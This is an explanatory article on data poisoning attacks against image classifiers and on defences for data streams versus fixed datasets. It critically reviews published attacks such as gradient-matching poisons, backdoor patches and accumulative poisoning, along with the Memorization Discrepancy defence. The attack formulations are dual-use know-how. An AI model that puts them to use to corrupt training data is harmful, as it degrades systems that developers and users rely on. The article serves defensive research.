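# Defending against data poisoning on fixed datasets and on data streams: do defences transfer?

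## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to train on a stream or on a fixed dataset?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, or adds new ones, so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead tampers with an input to a model that has already been trained. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

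Developers rarely make their own training data, which gives attackers an opportunity to tamper with it. They scrape the web, buy from vendors and download open datasets, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that nobody can practically inspect every example in collections of that size. Some attacks have happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn language from its users, and it learned offensive statements from them. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) count this as a real case of poisoning. Most of the research, though, concerns image classifiers.

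Some defences against data poisoning monitor a model while it trains. Whether such a defence transfers from one model to another depends on how the developer trains, particularly on whether all the data are available at the start.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a network might classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The loss is a number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label. It is close to zero when the network puts nearly all the probability on the correct class, and large when it puts most of it on other classes.

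Training means lowering the loss. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little, so the learner moves each parameter a small step the other way. Working this out over all 50,000 images for every step would be slow. The learner uses a batch instead, a small group of images, and the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \beta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(S_t; \theta_t)$$

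where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ updates, $S_t$ for the current batch, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on it, and $\beta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. With batches of 100 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 500 updates, and 40 epochs take 20,000. Developers usually save a copy of the parameters every so often. Each copy is a checkpoint, and anyone who runs an old checkpoint on an image can see what the network would have answered at that point in training.

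An example, poisoned or not, affects the model only through its gradient, which depends on both the example and the model's parameters at the time of the update. The same photograph can therefore change the parameters a lot in the first epoch and very little in the thirtieth.

### The same classifier, trained twice

Suppose a developer first trains this classifier on a fixed dataset, with all 50,000 images on disk before training begins. The network's parameters start at random values, which is called training from scratch, so at first it does no better than random guessing, which is right one time in ten. The developer trains it for dozens of epochs, shuffling the images before each one, so the network sees every image once per epoch in random order. If somebody has poisoned the dataset, the poison can affect training from the first epoch onwards, and the developer has no version of the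 network that was trained before the poison was added.

The developer could instead train the classifier on a stream, updating the model on each new batch in the order of arrival. Many recommendation systems learn in roughly this way, and in a working service the batches might contain user feedback or new pictures. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) simulated this with CIFAR-10 in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. They first trained the model on trusted data for 40 epochs, a phase called burn-in, which brought accuracy on test images to about 83%. They then began updating it on incoming batches. When the first untrusted image arrives, the developer already has a competent model and a set of checkpoints from before the attacker could interfere. Streaming also helps an attacker who can see the current model, because they can tailor the next poisoned batch to it.

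These two runs differ in both the order of the data and the model's starting point, but the two can vary separately. For example, a developer can download a trained model and adjust it on a fixed dataset. Cinà and colleagues treat this practice, called fine-tuning, as a separate scenario, and some poisons that work in it fail when the victim trains the whole network from scratch.

### What the attacker wants

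Researchers usually group poisoning attacks by the attacker's objective. Cinà and colleagues illustrate the three main objectives with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed limit signs.

In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to get signs wrong in general, until it is useless. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did this with CIFAR-10. They altered every training image slightly, until a network trained on clean images classified it as something else, but kept the original labels. A ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.56% accuracy on normal test images after training on the clean data, but only 6.25%, which is worse than guessing, after training from scratch on the altered data. Random noise within the same size limit left accuracy at 90.52%, so the size of the change cannot explain the damage. When they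 relabelled the altered images with the classes the first network had given them, new networks learned from them almost as well as from clean data. Training on the poison is therefore rather like training on mislabelled photographs, except that a person looking at them sees nothing wrong.

Cinà and colleagues object to attacks of this type because few attackers control a whole training set, and they doubt that anyone has yet shown a practical availability attack on deep networks. Fowl and colleagues, however, had in mind a social media company that controls all of its users' photos and wants to make them worthless to scrapers. Researchers also call an attack delusive when it alters only the inputs, as here.

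Targeted poisoning is much narrower. The attacker wants the model to mistake one particular stop sign, or a handful, for a speed limit sign and to work normally otherwise. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) picked a photo of an otter that was not in the training data and made newly trained networks misclassify it by slightly changing pictures of Labradors that made up 0.1% of the training images. The paper also describes a more worrying scenario, in which a luggage scanner works on every bag except the attacker's.

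A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger. In the road-sign example, the model classifies any stop sign with the trigger on it as a speed limit sign. NIST credits the first such attack to BadNets, in 2017, which added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Unlike in targeted poisoning, the attacker must be able to put the patch on the test image, but does not need to choose that image in advance.

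The usual measure of both targeted and backdoor poisoning is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Ordinary accuracy reveals very little about these attacks. NIST notes that standard performance metrics are usually enough to detect an availability attack, because performance falls so much, whereas a model that misclassifies a single targeted input still passes routine tests.

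### One formula for three objectives

All three objectives fit a single optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta};\, \theta)$$

On the right, the learner, unaware of the attack, looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest loss on the clean training data $D$ and the attacker's examples $D_p^{\delta}$ combined, where $\delta$ is the changes made to those examples. On the left, the attacker chooses the changes from the permitted set $\Delta$ that maximise $A$, the attacker's own measure of success. The attacker cannot set $\theta^*$ directly and can only influence it through the data the learner fits.

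The objectives differ only in $A$. In availability poisoning, the attacker maximises the loss on clean images outside the training set. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to prefer a false label for the chosen image, so $A$ is minus the loss on that image, computed with the false label. Cinà and colleagues also subtract the loss on ordinary images, so the attacker gains when the model otherwise works well. In a backdoor attack, the attacker maximises the same quantity over images that carry the trigger.

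*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still uses one version of the formula for both general and targeted attacks, changing only the set of examples that enters $A$. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats poisoning as the same two-level game, but for a much simpler kind of model.

For a deep network, solving it directly is out of reach. To learn how one pixel affects $\theta^*$, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, all 20,000 updates of it in a 40-epoch run. Attackers take shortcuts. Fowl and colleagues dropped the inner problem altogether and raised the loss of one fixed network that they had trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues matched gradients. They looked for changes $\delta_i$ to $P$ training images such that

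$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{false}};\, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \delta_i, y_i;\, \theta)$$

The left side is the gradient the learner would follow if the otter were in the dataset with the label "dog". The right side is the average gradient of the altered dog pictures, whose labels are correct. When the two point the same way, every step the learner takes to fit the dogs also moves the network towards labelling the otter a dog. In practice, Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction of the gradients, and only at the parameters of a single trained network. The altered pictures still fooled new networks trained from other random starting points.

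For a stream, Pang and colleagues replace the full minimisation in the inner problem with a single update on the poisoned batch, so the attacker can calculate the effect of the next step directly.

Although the objectives share a formula, the poisons can look different during training. A poison that lowers accuracy on all inputs and one that causes a single otter to be misclassified can change the parameters in quite unrelated ways, so a defender who has learned to recognise one may well miss the other.

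The set $\Delta$ expresses any requirement that the poison be stealthy. A clean-label poison is one whose label still looks correct to a person. The BadNets images are not clean-label, since a person would quickly see that "speed limit" is the wrong label for a picture of a stop sign. Attackers often have to use clean-label poisons because somebody else assigns the labels. In NIST's example, an attacker can submit malware files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus tools then label them.

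Researchers limit how much each pixel may change so that a poisoned picture still looks like the original. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection lets the attacker shift any value by at most 8. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may change every pixel within this limit. Even with a limit of 4, the poison of Fowl and colleagues reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 40%.

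### Kinds of defence

Filtering removes suspicious examples from the data; an early method tested each example and discarded it if adding it lowered the model's accuracy. Correction keeps the suspicious example but alters its input to undo the attacker's change. Robust training modifies the learning procedure so that a few bad examples have less influence, for instance by leaving the examples with the highest loss out of the update. A certificate is a proof that poison up to a stated amount cannot change a prediction. One way to obtain a certificate is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and take a vote among their predictions. Learning-dynamics defences track how losses, outputs or gradients change during training to find examples that behave unusually. A defender can use the results to filter or correct the data.

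These defences are appealing because many of the others work poorly against poisoned examples that look statistically ordinary. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against two such kinds, clean-label poison and stealthy backdoors. These examples may still have an unusual effect on the model, which would show during training.

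### The question left open in 2023

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a learning-dynamics defence for streams. It uses a measure they called Memorization Discrepancy, the difference between the outputs of an earlier checkpoint and the current model on the same example. In the appendix, they acknowledged "a certain gap in generalizing our method to an offline setting", such as training from scratch on poisoned samples. They thought the method might need "more improvement or adjustment" there, but did not say what kind.

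They were more hopeful that their measure could work on other kinds of poison because, they argued, it makes no special assumption about how the attacker generates the poison. But they had concentrated on delusive attacks, and other attackers have different objectives, so they left the extension to future work. A defence might cope with a dataset that was poisoned from the start but miss the single otter, or it might catch the otter only when it has earlier clean data to compare with.

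## How does a defence built for data streams detect poison?

Memorization Discrepancy was designed to counter one attack on data streams, accumulative poisoning. The attacker first makes the model fragile over time, then breaks it with a single batch.

### Accumulative poisoning

An attacker who can tamper with a stream might make every update as harmful as possible, a strategy Pang and colleagues call greedy. Accuracy then falls a little with each batch, so a developer who monitors it can stop training before the damage becomes serious. Their alternative attack has two phases. In the accumulative phase, the attacker feeds in poisoned batches that barely affect accuracy but change how the model will respond to one later batch. In the second phase, that batch arrives, and a single update ruins the model before any monitor can react.

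They call the last batch the trigger batch. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it is training data, and the attacker does not need to alter any test images.

To see how the attack works, consider one update with learning rate $\beta$. Let $L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ be the loss on some clean images that the attacker uses to measure the model, and $g_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ the gradient of that loss. Let $g_T(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on the incoming batch $S_T$. Once the learner has taken a step on this batch, the loss on the clean images is approximately

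$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{T+1}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) - \beta \, g_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) \cdot g_T(\theta_T)$$

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. This is usually the case in normal training, so learning from new pictures of frogs and trucks also lowers the loss on other such pictures. If the inner product is strongly negative, a step that fits the new batch makes the model worse on other data.

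A greedy attacker tries to make the inner product negative by altering only $S_T$. But both gradients also depend on the parameters $\theta_T$, and the attacker can influence those through the batches that come earlier. If $\tilde\theta_T$ stands for the parameters after the accumulative phase and $g_{\text{trig}}$ for the gradient on the trigger batch, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min \; g_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta_T) \cdot g_{\text{trig}}(\tilde\theta_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta_T) \le L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) + \gamma$$

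The constraint keeps the attack quiet by limiting the rise in clean loss before the trigger to a small amount $\gamma$. The value of the loss doesn't determine its slope, so the next update can badly damage a model that still classifies images well. Each poisoned batch in the quiet phase is therefore a compromise between teaching the model roughly what the clean batch would have taught it and making the inner product for the trigger batch more negative.

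### How much damage does it do?

In the main result, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.09% to 27.66% after one update on an entirely clean trigger batch. The quiet phase before it lasted 1,000 updates and followed 20,000 clean ones, so under 5% of the data the model had seen was poisoned.

However, this figure comes from a simulation of federated learning, where many devices each compute an update from their own data and send it to a central server. The simulated attacker altered the gradients, not the images. This gives an attacker much more power, because nobody can check a gradient by eye and the altered gradient need not be one that any real image would produce. Unless the server limits each device's contribution separately, one malicious device in a hundred can cancel out the updates from the other ninety-nine.

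Pang and colleagues also simulated online learning, in which the attacker could only perturb images, and the damage was far smaller. With the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 1.27 points. After an accumulative phase, the largest fall was 6.72 points. When they raised the limit to 0.1, about three times as high, the largest fall was 11.99 points, from 81.34% to 69.35%. In separate runs that varied the share of each batch the attacker could alter, the largest fall was 12.40 points.

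Some of these figures also overstate what an attacker could do by supplying images alone. In the run with the 11.99-point fall, Pang and colleagues raised the learner's momentum, the fraction of the previous step that carries over into the next one, from 0.9 to 1.1. Someone who only supplies images would not normally control that setting. Without the change, the fall was 11.04 points. The accumulative phase does amplify poison in images several times over, but the evidence in this paper supports a loss of around ten points, not fifty-five, when an attacker can only change training examples.

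The attack was also harder to stop with simple defences such as gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. In the federated simulation, a limit of 1 almost completely neutralised a single poisoned batch, leaving accuracy at about 83%. With the same limit, the accumulative attack still reduced accuracy to between 62% and 74%, depending on how strongly the attacker favoured damage over secrecy. A tighter limit helped more but slowed ordinary learning. In the online simulation, Pang and colleagues tested four anomaly detectors, which look for images with unusual features. The detectors scored accumulative poison as less unusual than greedy poison.

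Greedy attacks may be stronger than this comparison suggests. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) found that properly calibrated greedy attacks can do as much harm as attacks by someone who knows the whole future stream. Its exact results are for linear regression, a much simpler model, though experiments with neural networks showed similar patterns. The two findings are compatible because Pang and colleagues focused on the drop in a single step, before anyone can intervene.

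### Comparing the model with its own past

Zhu and colleagues started from the observation that an attacker of this kind shapes the poison to the current model, and usually not to the model as it was twenty epochs earlier. A developer who saves checkpoints still has that older version.

Let $\hat{x}$ be a poisoned image, $\theta^t$ the current parameters and $\theta^{t-k}$ those of a checkpoint from $k$ epochs earlier. The function $f$ turns an image into a list of class probabilities. Memorization Discrepancy is then

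$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x};\theta^{t-k}),\, f(\hat{x};\theta^{t})\big)$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is some measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Zhu and colleagues mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when the lists $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they diverge. They saw the same pattern with another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The defender can calculate the score for any image without knowing whether it is poisoned, and without having the original version of the picture.

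In a made-up example with two classes, frog and truck, the old checkpoint gives a clean picture of a frog a 60% probability of being a frog. The current model, which has trained for longer, gives it 90%, and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.31. Now suppose an attacker alters the picture so that the current model gives frog only 10%. The old checkpoint still gives frog about 60%, because it has different parameters and the alteration has little effect on it. The divergence is now about 0.75, so the poisoned picture has a higher score than the clean one, even though the two look the same to a person.

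In practice, clean images also score above zero, because the model has changed since the checkpoint. The defence therefore needs poison to score clearly higher than clean images. Zhu and colleagues found that the two were hard to separate with a recent checkpoint and easier to separate with an older one. They tested three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, and the average scores were as follows.

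| Network | Images | 4 epochs back | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Clean | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 2.46 |
| ResNet | Poisoned | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 4.02 | 4.10 |
| VGG-11 | Clean | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| VGG-11 | Poisoned | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 3.65 | 14.54 |
| SmallCNN | Clean | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1.05 | 1.89 |
| SmallCNN | Poisoned | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 3.74 | 5.80 |

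For the ResNet and the small network, the poison has the higher average score at every interval. For VGG-11, an older design, clean images have the higher average at five of the six intervals that Zhu and colleagues tested up to 24 epochs, and the poison's average is clearly higher only at 28. They conclude that the phenomenon "generally exists" across networks, which is fair for long intervals. But their main experiments on CIFAR-10 used a checkpoint from 20 epochs before the stream began, and with VGG-11 that choice would give clean data a slightly higher average score than poison.

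The size of the attacker's changes also matters, since smaller changes bring the scores of clean and poisoned images closer together. Harmless but unfamiliar images can have raised scores too, as Zhu and colleagues found when they tested a CIFAR-10 model on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The poison's scores were more sensitive to the age of the checkpoint, which could help to tell the two apart. They add that a developer can easily tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images such as frogs and trucks. That would help less in a service where the incoming pictures gradually change for innocent reasons.

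### The theorem behind the measure

Zhu and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why older checkpoints separate the images better. Write $\hat{x}_t$ for an image poisoned against the model at time $t$, and $x$ for the clean original. The theorem says that, during some period of training,

$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x}_t;\theta^t), f(\hat{x}_{t-k};\theta^{t-k})\big) - \mathbb{D}\big(f(x;\theta^t), f(x;\theta^{t-k})\big) \propto \mathcal{L}(S;\theta^{t-k}) - \mathcal{L}(S;\theta^t)$$

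The left side is the extra discrepancy that comes from poisoning. The right side is how much the loss on clean data $S$ has fallen since the checkpoint. An older checkpoint usually has a higher loss, which makes the right side larger, so the extra discrepancy should be larger too.

Zhu and colleagues assume most of what their argument requires. They start by assuming that, for a given model, the gap between the outputs on a poisoned image and on its clean original is proportional to the distance between the model's current loss and the high loss that the attacker wants. It is plausible that a well-trained model is further from the attacker's goal, so the attacker has to change its outputs more, but they do not derive the proportionality. They then assume a similar proportionality for gradients, carry it over to losses and outputs, and subtract the relation at one time from the relation at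 the other, although these steps do not in general preserve proportionality.

The theorem also does not match the measure. The theorem compares two different poisoned images, one made for the current model and one made for the old checkpoint. Memorization Discrepancy runs the same poisoned image through both models, because a defender receives only one version of the image.

So the theorem is better read as a motivation for the measure than as a guarantee. Experiments give more useful support. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that the discrepancy was roughly proportional to the fall in loss for checkpoints between epochs 5 and 40. Before epoch 5 the relation was inconsistent, which they attributed to unstable optimisation. A stream that begins after a long burn-in avoids this early period, but a model trained from scratch on poisoned data goes through it.

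### From a score to a defence

When an image gets a high score, the developer still has to decide what to do with it. Zhu and colleagues correct suspicious images instead of discarding them, using a method they call Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction.

1. The developer picks one checkpoint from the burn-in phase and keeps it for the whole stream. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used the one from epoch 20 of 40.
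2. For the $m$-th batch of the stream, the developer sets a threshold $P = \mu + \tau m$. On CIFAR-10, $\mu$ was 0.5 and $\tau$ was 0.02, so the threshold was 0.52 for the first batch and 0.70 for the tenth.
3. The method calculates the Memorization Discrepancy of every image in the batch. If an image's score is at or below $P$, the image stays as it is.
4. If the score is above $P$, the method changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the image's loss under its given label. It then calculates the score again.
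5. It repeats this until the score is no longer above $P$ or it has made a fixed number of changes. The corrected image must stay within a set distance of the one that arrived.
6. The learner updates the model on the corrected batch as usual.

The correction in step 4 is the reverse of how an attacker makes an adversarial image. The attacker moves the pixels so that the loss goes up, and the defender moves them back down:

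$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\tilde{x} - s \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, y; \theta))\big)$$

Here $s$ is the size of each change, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the image back within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of the received version. Other researchers had already proposed adversarial training as a defence against delusive poison, and the version that Zhu and colleagues compared against corrects every image in this way. That is harmful when most images are clean, because the model learns from pictures that are easier than the real ones. Stopping early is meant to limit this harm.

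The threshold has to rise because the checkpoint is fixed while the current model keeps learning. In one measurement on clean CIFAR-10 data, the average score grew from 0.29 in the first batch to 0.78 in the eleventh. The threshold reaches only 0.72 by then, so if the score and the threshold used the same checkpoint, the average clean image would be above the threshold.

The developer estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from trusted images in the burn-in phase, and the right values vary a lot. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Zhu and colleagues needed $\mu = 1.7$ and $\tau = 0.1$. They list the effort of setting the threshold as a limitation of the method.

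### Results on three simulated streams

Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a 40-epoch burn-in, as Pang and colleagues did, and then streamed in batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The attacker could see the model and tailor each batch to it. Once the poison had raised the training loss past a fixed level, the attacker sent the trigger batch. Zhu and colleagues also ran each defence on 100 clean batches to measure any harm it does when there is no attack.

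| Test accuracy (%) | No defence | Gradient clipping | Adversarial training | Discrepancy-aware correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, after trigger | 50.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, clean stream | 84.4 | 86.2 | 77.2 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-100, after trigger | 32.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-100, clean stream | 55.8 | 60.2 | 49.5 | 55.0 |
| SVHN, after trigger | 70.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
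| SVHN, clean stream | 93.4 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 |

On CIFAR-10, where the model began at 86.3% accuracy, each of the three defences prevented a loss of about 25 points, and the new method was about two points more accurate than the other two. On SVHN, the new method and adversarial training differed by 0.1 points, less than the variation between repeated runs, and the final step lowered the new method's accuracy slightly more (1.1 points against 0.9). On CIFAR-100, the new method's one-point lead was also smaller than the variation between runs.

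The selective method's advantage over adversarial training is clearest without an attack. On a clean CIFAR-10 stream, it kept accuracy at 84.7%, while correcting every image lowered accuracy to 77.2%. Zhu and colleagues also tried four variants of adversarial training, and the best reached 76.2% after the trigger.

Clipping is the stronger alternative to discrepancy-aware correction. It did better on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 streams, nearly matched the correction on SVHN, and needs neither an old checkpoint nor a discrepancy threshold. It is also much faster, taking 0.025 seconds for a CIFAR-10 batch, compared with 0.324 seconds for the correction. The correction was two points more accurate under attack, but a developer would have to value those points highly to accept thirteen times the computing time. The difference was smaller on SVHN, where the correction took 0.069 seconds.

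The attack in these runs was not especially quiet. The first poisoned batch cut the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 86.3% to 75.7%. Pang and colleagues had stopped their quiet phase when accuracy fell below about 80%, because a monitor might notice the drop. On CIFAR-10, the defended models received only three poisoned batches before the trigger, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that last hundreds of updates.

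A small federated experiment did last that long. The server in a federated setup never receives individual images, so the method cannot correct them. Zhu and colleagues instead used the discrepancy to decide when to clip gradients. After 500 poisoned steps, accuracy was 69.2% with no defence, 79.0% with ordinary clipping and 79.8% with clipping guided by the discrepancy, a gain of only 0.8 percentage points over ordinary clipping.

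### False alarms and missed poison

On 50 batches of clean CIFAR-10 data, 28% of the checks met the condition for correction. For CIFAR-100, it was 24%. If the defence deleted everything above the threshold, it would discard about a quarter of the good data. Correction does less harm because a clean picture with a few slightly altered pixels is still useful, which is probably why accuracy on the clean stream barely fell.

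Lowering the threshold stops more of the examples but reduces accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues found when they tested three levels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 87.1% at the high threshold to 83.7% at the medium one and 80.8% at the low one, while the share of examples that got past the defence fell from 87.5% to 37.5% and then 12.5%. They call this share the attack success rate, but it measures evasion of the filter, not whether the model ends up doing what the attacker wants.

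A lower threshold does not necessarily protect the model better. Zhu and colleagues found that, under continuing poison, accuracy had fallen to 77.1% by the fifth batch when the threshold started at 0.5, and to 77.0% when it started at 0.1, which subjects many more images to correction. Catching more of the poison made almost no difference, which suggests that the weak point at these settings is correction, not detection. Accuracy fell further when the threshold started at 0.8, reaching 66.5% by the fourth batch.

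The choice of checkpoint also matters. When the developer used the epoch-30 checkpoint but kept the threshold that suited epoch 20, accuracy after the trigger was 63.6%. Re-estimating the threshold from clean data restored accuracy to 76.8%. With an epoch-10 checkpoint, the old threshold still worked, and accuracy was 77.1%. The method therefore needs trusted data both to train a checkpoint that the attacker has not influenced and to work out which scores are normal for that checkpoint.

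### Attackers who know less, or more

The explanation for why the measure works assumes a state-aware attacker, one who shapes each poison to the current model. How many real attackers have that much access is debatable. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that update themselves on the inputs they receive after deployment. They argued that earlier work had given attackers unrealistic powers, and in their benchmarks the models were more robust than researchers had believed. However, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which covers models that learn a sequence of tasks, still assumes a strong attacker who knows the model's current state.

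*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) presents an attack that can harm continual learning models without any access to the trained model. It also reports that nobody had yet evaluated existing poisoning defences in that setting. Memorization Discrepancy might have more trouble detecting this kind of poison, because the poison isn't tailored to the model's current parameters.

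Zhu and colleagues also tested a milder case, in which the attacker made the poison with an older checkpoint instead of the current model. With their defence in place, accuracy after the trigger was 78.2% for poison made with the epoch-30 checkpoint, 78.9% for epoch 20 and 79.7% for epoch 10, compared with 77.3% for the fully informed attacker. They did not report the same attacks on an undefended model, so it is unclear whether the defence caught the poison or the poison was weaker because it was made for the wrong model.

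An attacker might also know about the defence. Zhu and colleagues let such an attacker see the saved checkpoint and add a penalty for Memorization Discrepancy when making the poison. Heavier penalties made the poison less damaging. Accuracy after the trigger was 51.3% without a penalty, and 59.9%, 69.8% and 74.9% with penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that an attacker cannot evade the measure without losing much of the poison's effect, whereas someone trying to fool a finished model can often find another image that is both harmful and inconspicuous.

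This is encouraging, but the test used ordinary training, with the defence switched off. It shows that hiding weakens the poison, but doesn't show how much of the hidden poison would get through or what it would do to a defended model. If the poison with the heaviest penalty all passed the threshold, it would leave the model at about 74.9%, lower than the 77.3% that the defence achieved against an attacker who didn't try to hide.

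## What changes for attacker and defender when the dataset is fixed in advance?

An attacker who poisons a stream can keep adapting to the current model, but one who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose every alteration before training starts. The table compares a stream that starts after a clean burn-in phase with training from scratch on a fixed dataset.

| | Stream after a burn-in phase | Fixed dataset, training from scratch |
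|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before each batch, for as long as they have access | Once, before training |
| What the attacker can see | Possibly the current model | Only substitute models that they train themselves |
| Who decides the order | The attacker can time the poison | The developer shuffles at random |
| How often the model trains on a poisoned example | Usually once | Once in every epoch |
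| When poison first affects the model | After the burn-in phase | In the first epoch |
| What the defender can inspect | The batches so far | The whole dataset, as often as they like |
| How the defender can undo damage | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Remove suspicious examples and retrain |
| What the defender knows to be clean | The burn-in data and its checkpoints | Nothing, unless they have a trusted set |

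Accumulative poisoning needs most of the powers that the stream column gives the attacker, and shuffling prevents it. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset, a random batch of 100 images contains about ten poisoned ones, and a batch made up entirely of poisoned images is practically impossible. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) argues that poisoning a stream is potentially the more severe threat because the attacker can adapt.

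Committing in advance limits the attacker less than it might seem, though, because poison made with one network can also work against others, as the dog pictures of Geiping and colleagues did.

With a fixed dataset, the defender has more time and can see all the data. They can compare each image with every other image in its class, track its loss over many epochs, and retrain the model without it. On a stream, the defender has to decide about each batch before seeing the next one. But if a model trained on a stream starts behaving oddly on Tuesday, the developer can check the data that arrived that day. Shuffling a fixed dataset removes this link between when data arrived and when the model changed.

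### How much poison does the model see?

Poisoning rates from the two settings are hard to compare. Pang and colleagues give a formula for the share of poisoned examples among everything a streamed model has trained on:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r \, E_{\text{poison}}}{E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{poison}}}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of each batch that the attacker poisons, $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean burn-in epochs, and $E_{\text{poison}}$ is the number of epochs under attack. If a model trains for 40 clean epochs and then two epochs of fully poisoned batches, the poisoned share of its training is $2/42$, or 4.76%. If the attacker instead poisons 10% of a fixed dataset, the poisoned share is 10%, however long training lasts.

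For the poisoned share to reach 10% on the stream, the attacker would have to send only poisoned images for almost four and a half epochs. If they could alter only one image in ten, the share would be 0.48% after two epochs and would approach 10% without ever reaching it.

The attacker's effort also differs. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means altering 5,000 images, and training for 40 epochs uses them 200,000 times in total. In the stream example, the attacker has to produce 100,000 poisoned images, spread over 1,000 updates, but can tailor each batch to the current model, and the poison in each batch arrives together. A stream attack that poisons 4.76% of the data could therefore be weaker or stronger than a dataset attack that poisons the same share.

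A streamed model can also recover when the attack stops. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, used this in a defence that combines the predictions of a fast-learning and a slow-learning classifier. On a stream of handwritten digits, the fast classifier's weight fell from 0.92 before the attack to 0.08 during it, so the combined predictions came mostly from the slow classifier, which the poison had hardly changed. The fast classifier regained its weight once it had recovered. The defender needs clean data to set the weights (200 examples in this test) and needs the attack to end. With a fixed dataset the attack doesn't end, because the model trains on the same poison in every epoch.

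### Attackers who know the whole stream

Much of the research on streams assumes an attacker who knows more than any real attacker would, and the names for these attackers have changed. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines two attackers who know all the examples in the stream and their order in advance, and can alter a limited number of them. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model. A fully online attacker wants to do harm throughout the stream, a goal that makes sense if people use the model the whole time, as with a tool that predicts share prices.

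A year later, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, kept the all-knowing semi-online attacker but made the fully online one more realistic. This attacker knows only the examples that have already arrived and can insert poison only at positions set in advance. Results on "fully online" attacks in the 2018 paper therefore apply to a much better informed attacker than those in the 2019 paper.

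An attacker who knows the whole stream faces what is in effect an offline problem. In the semi-online case, leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, they solve

$$\max_{S'} \; f(\theta_T) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t; S'_t)$$

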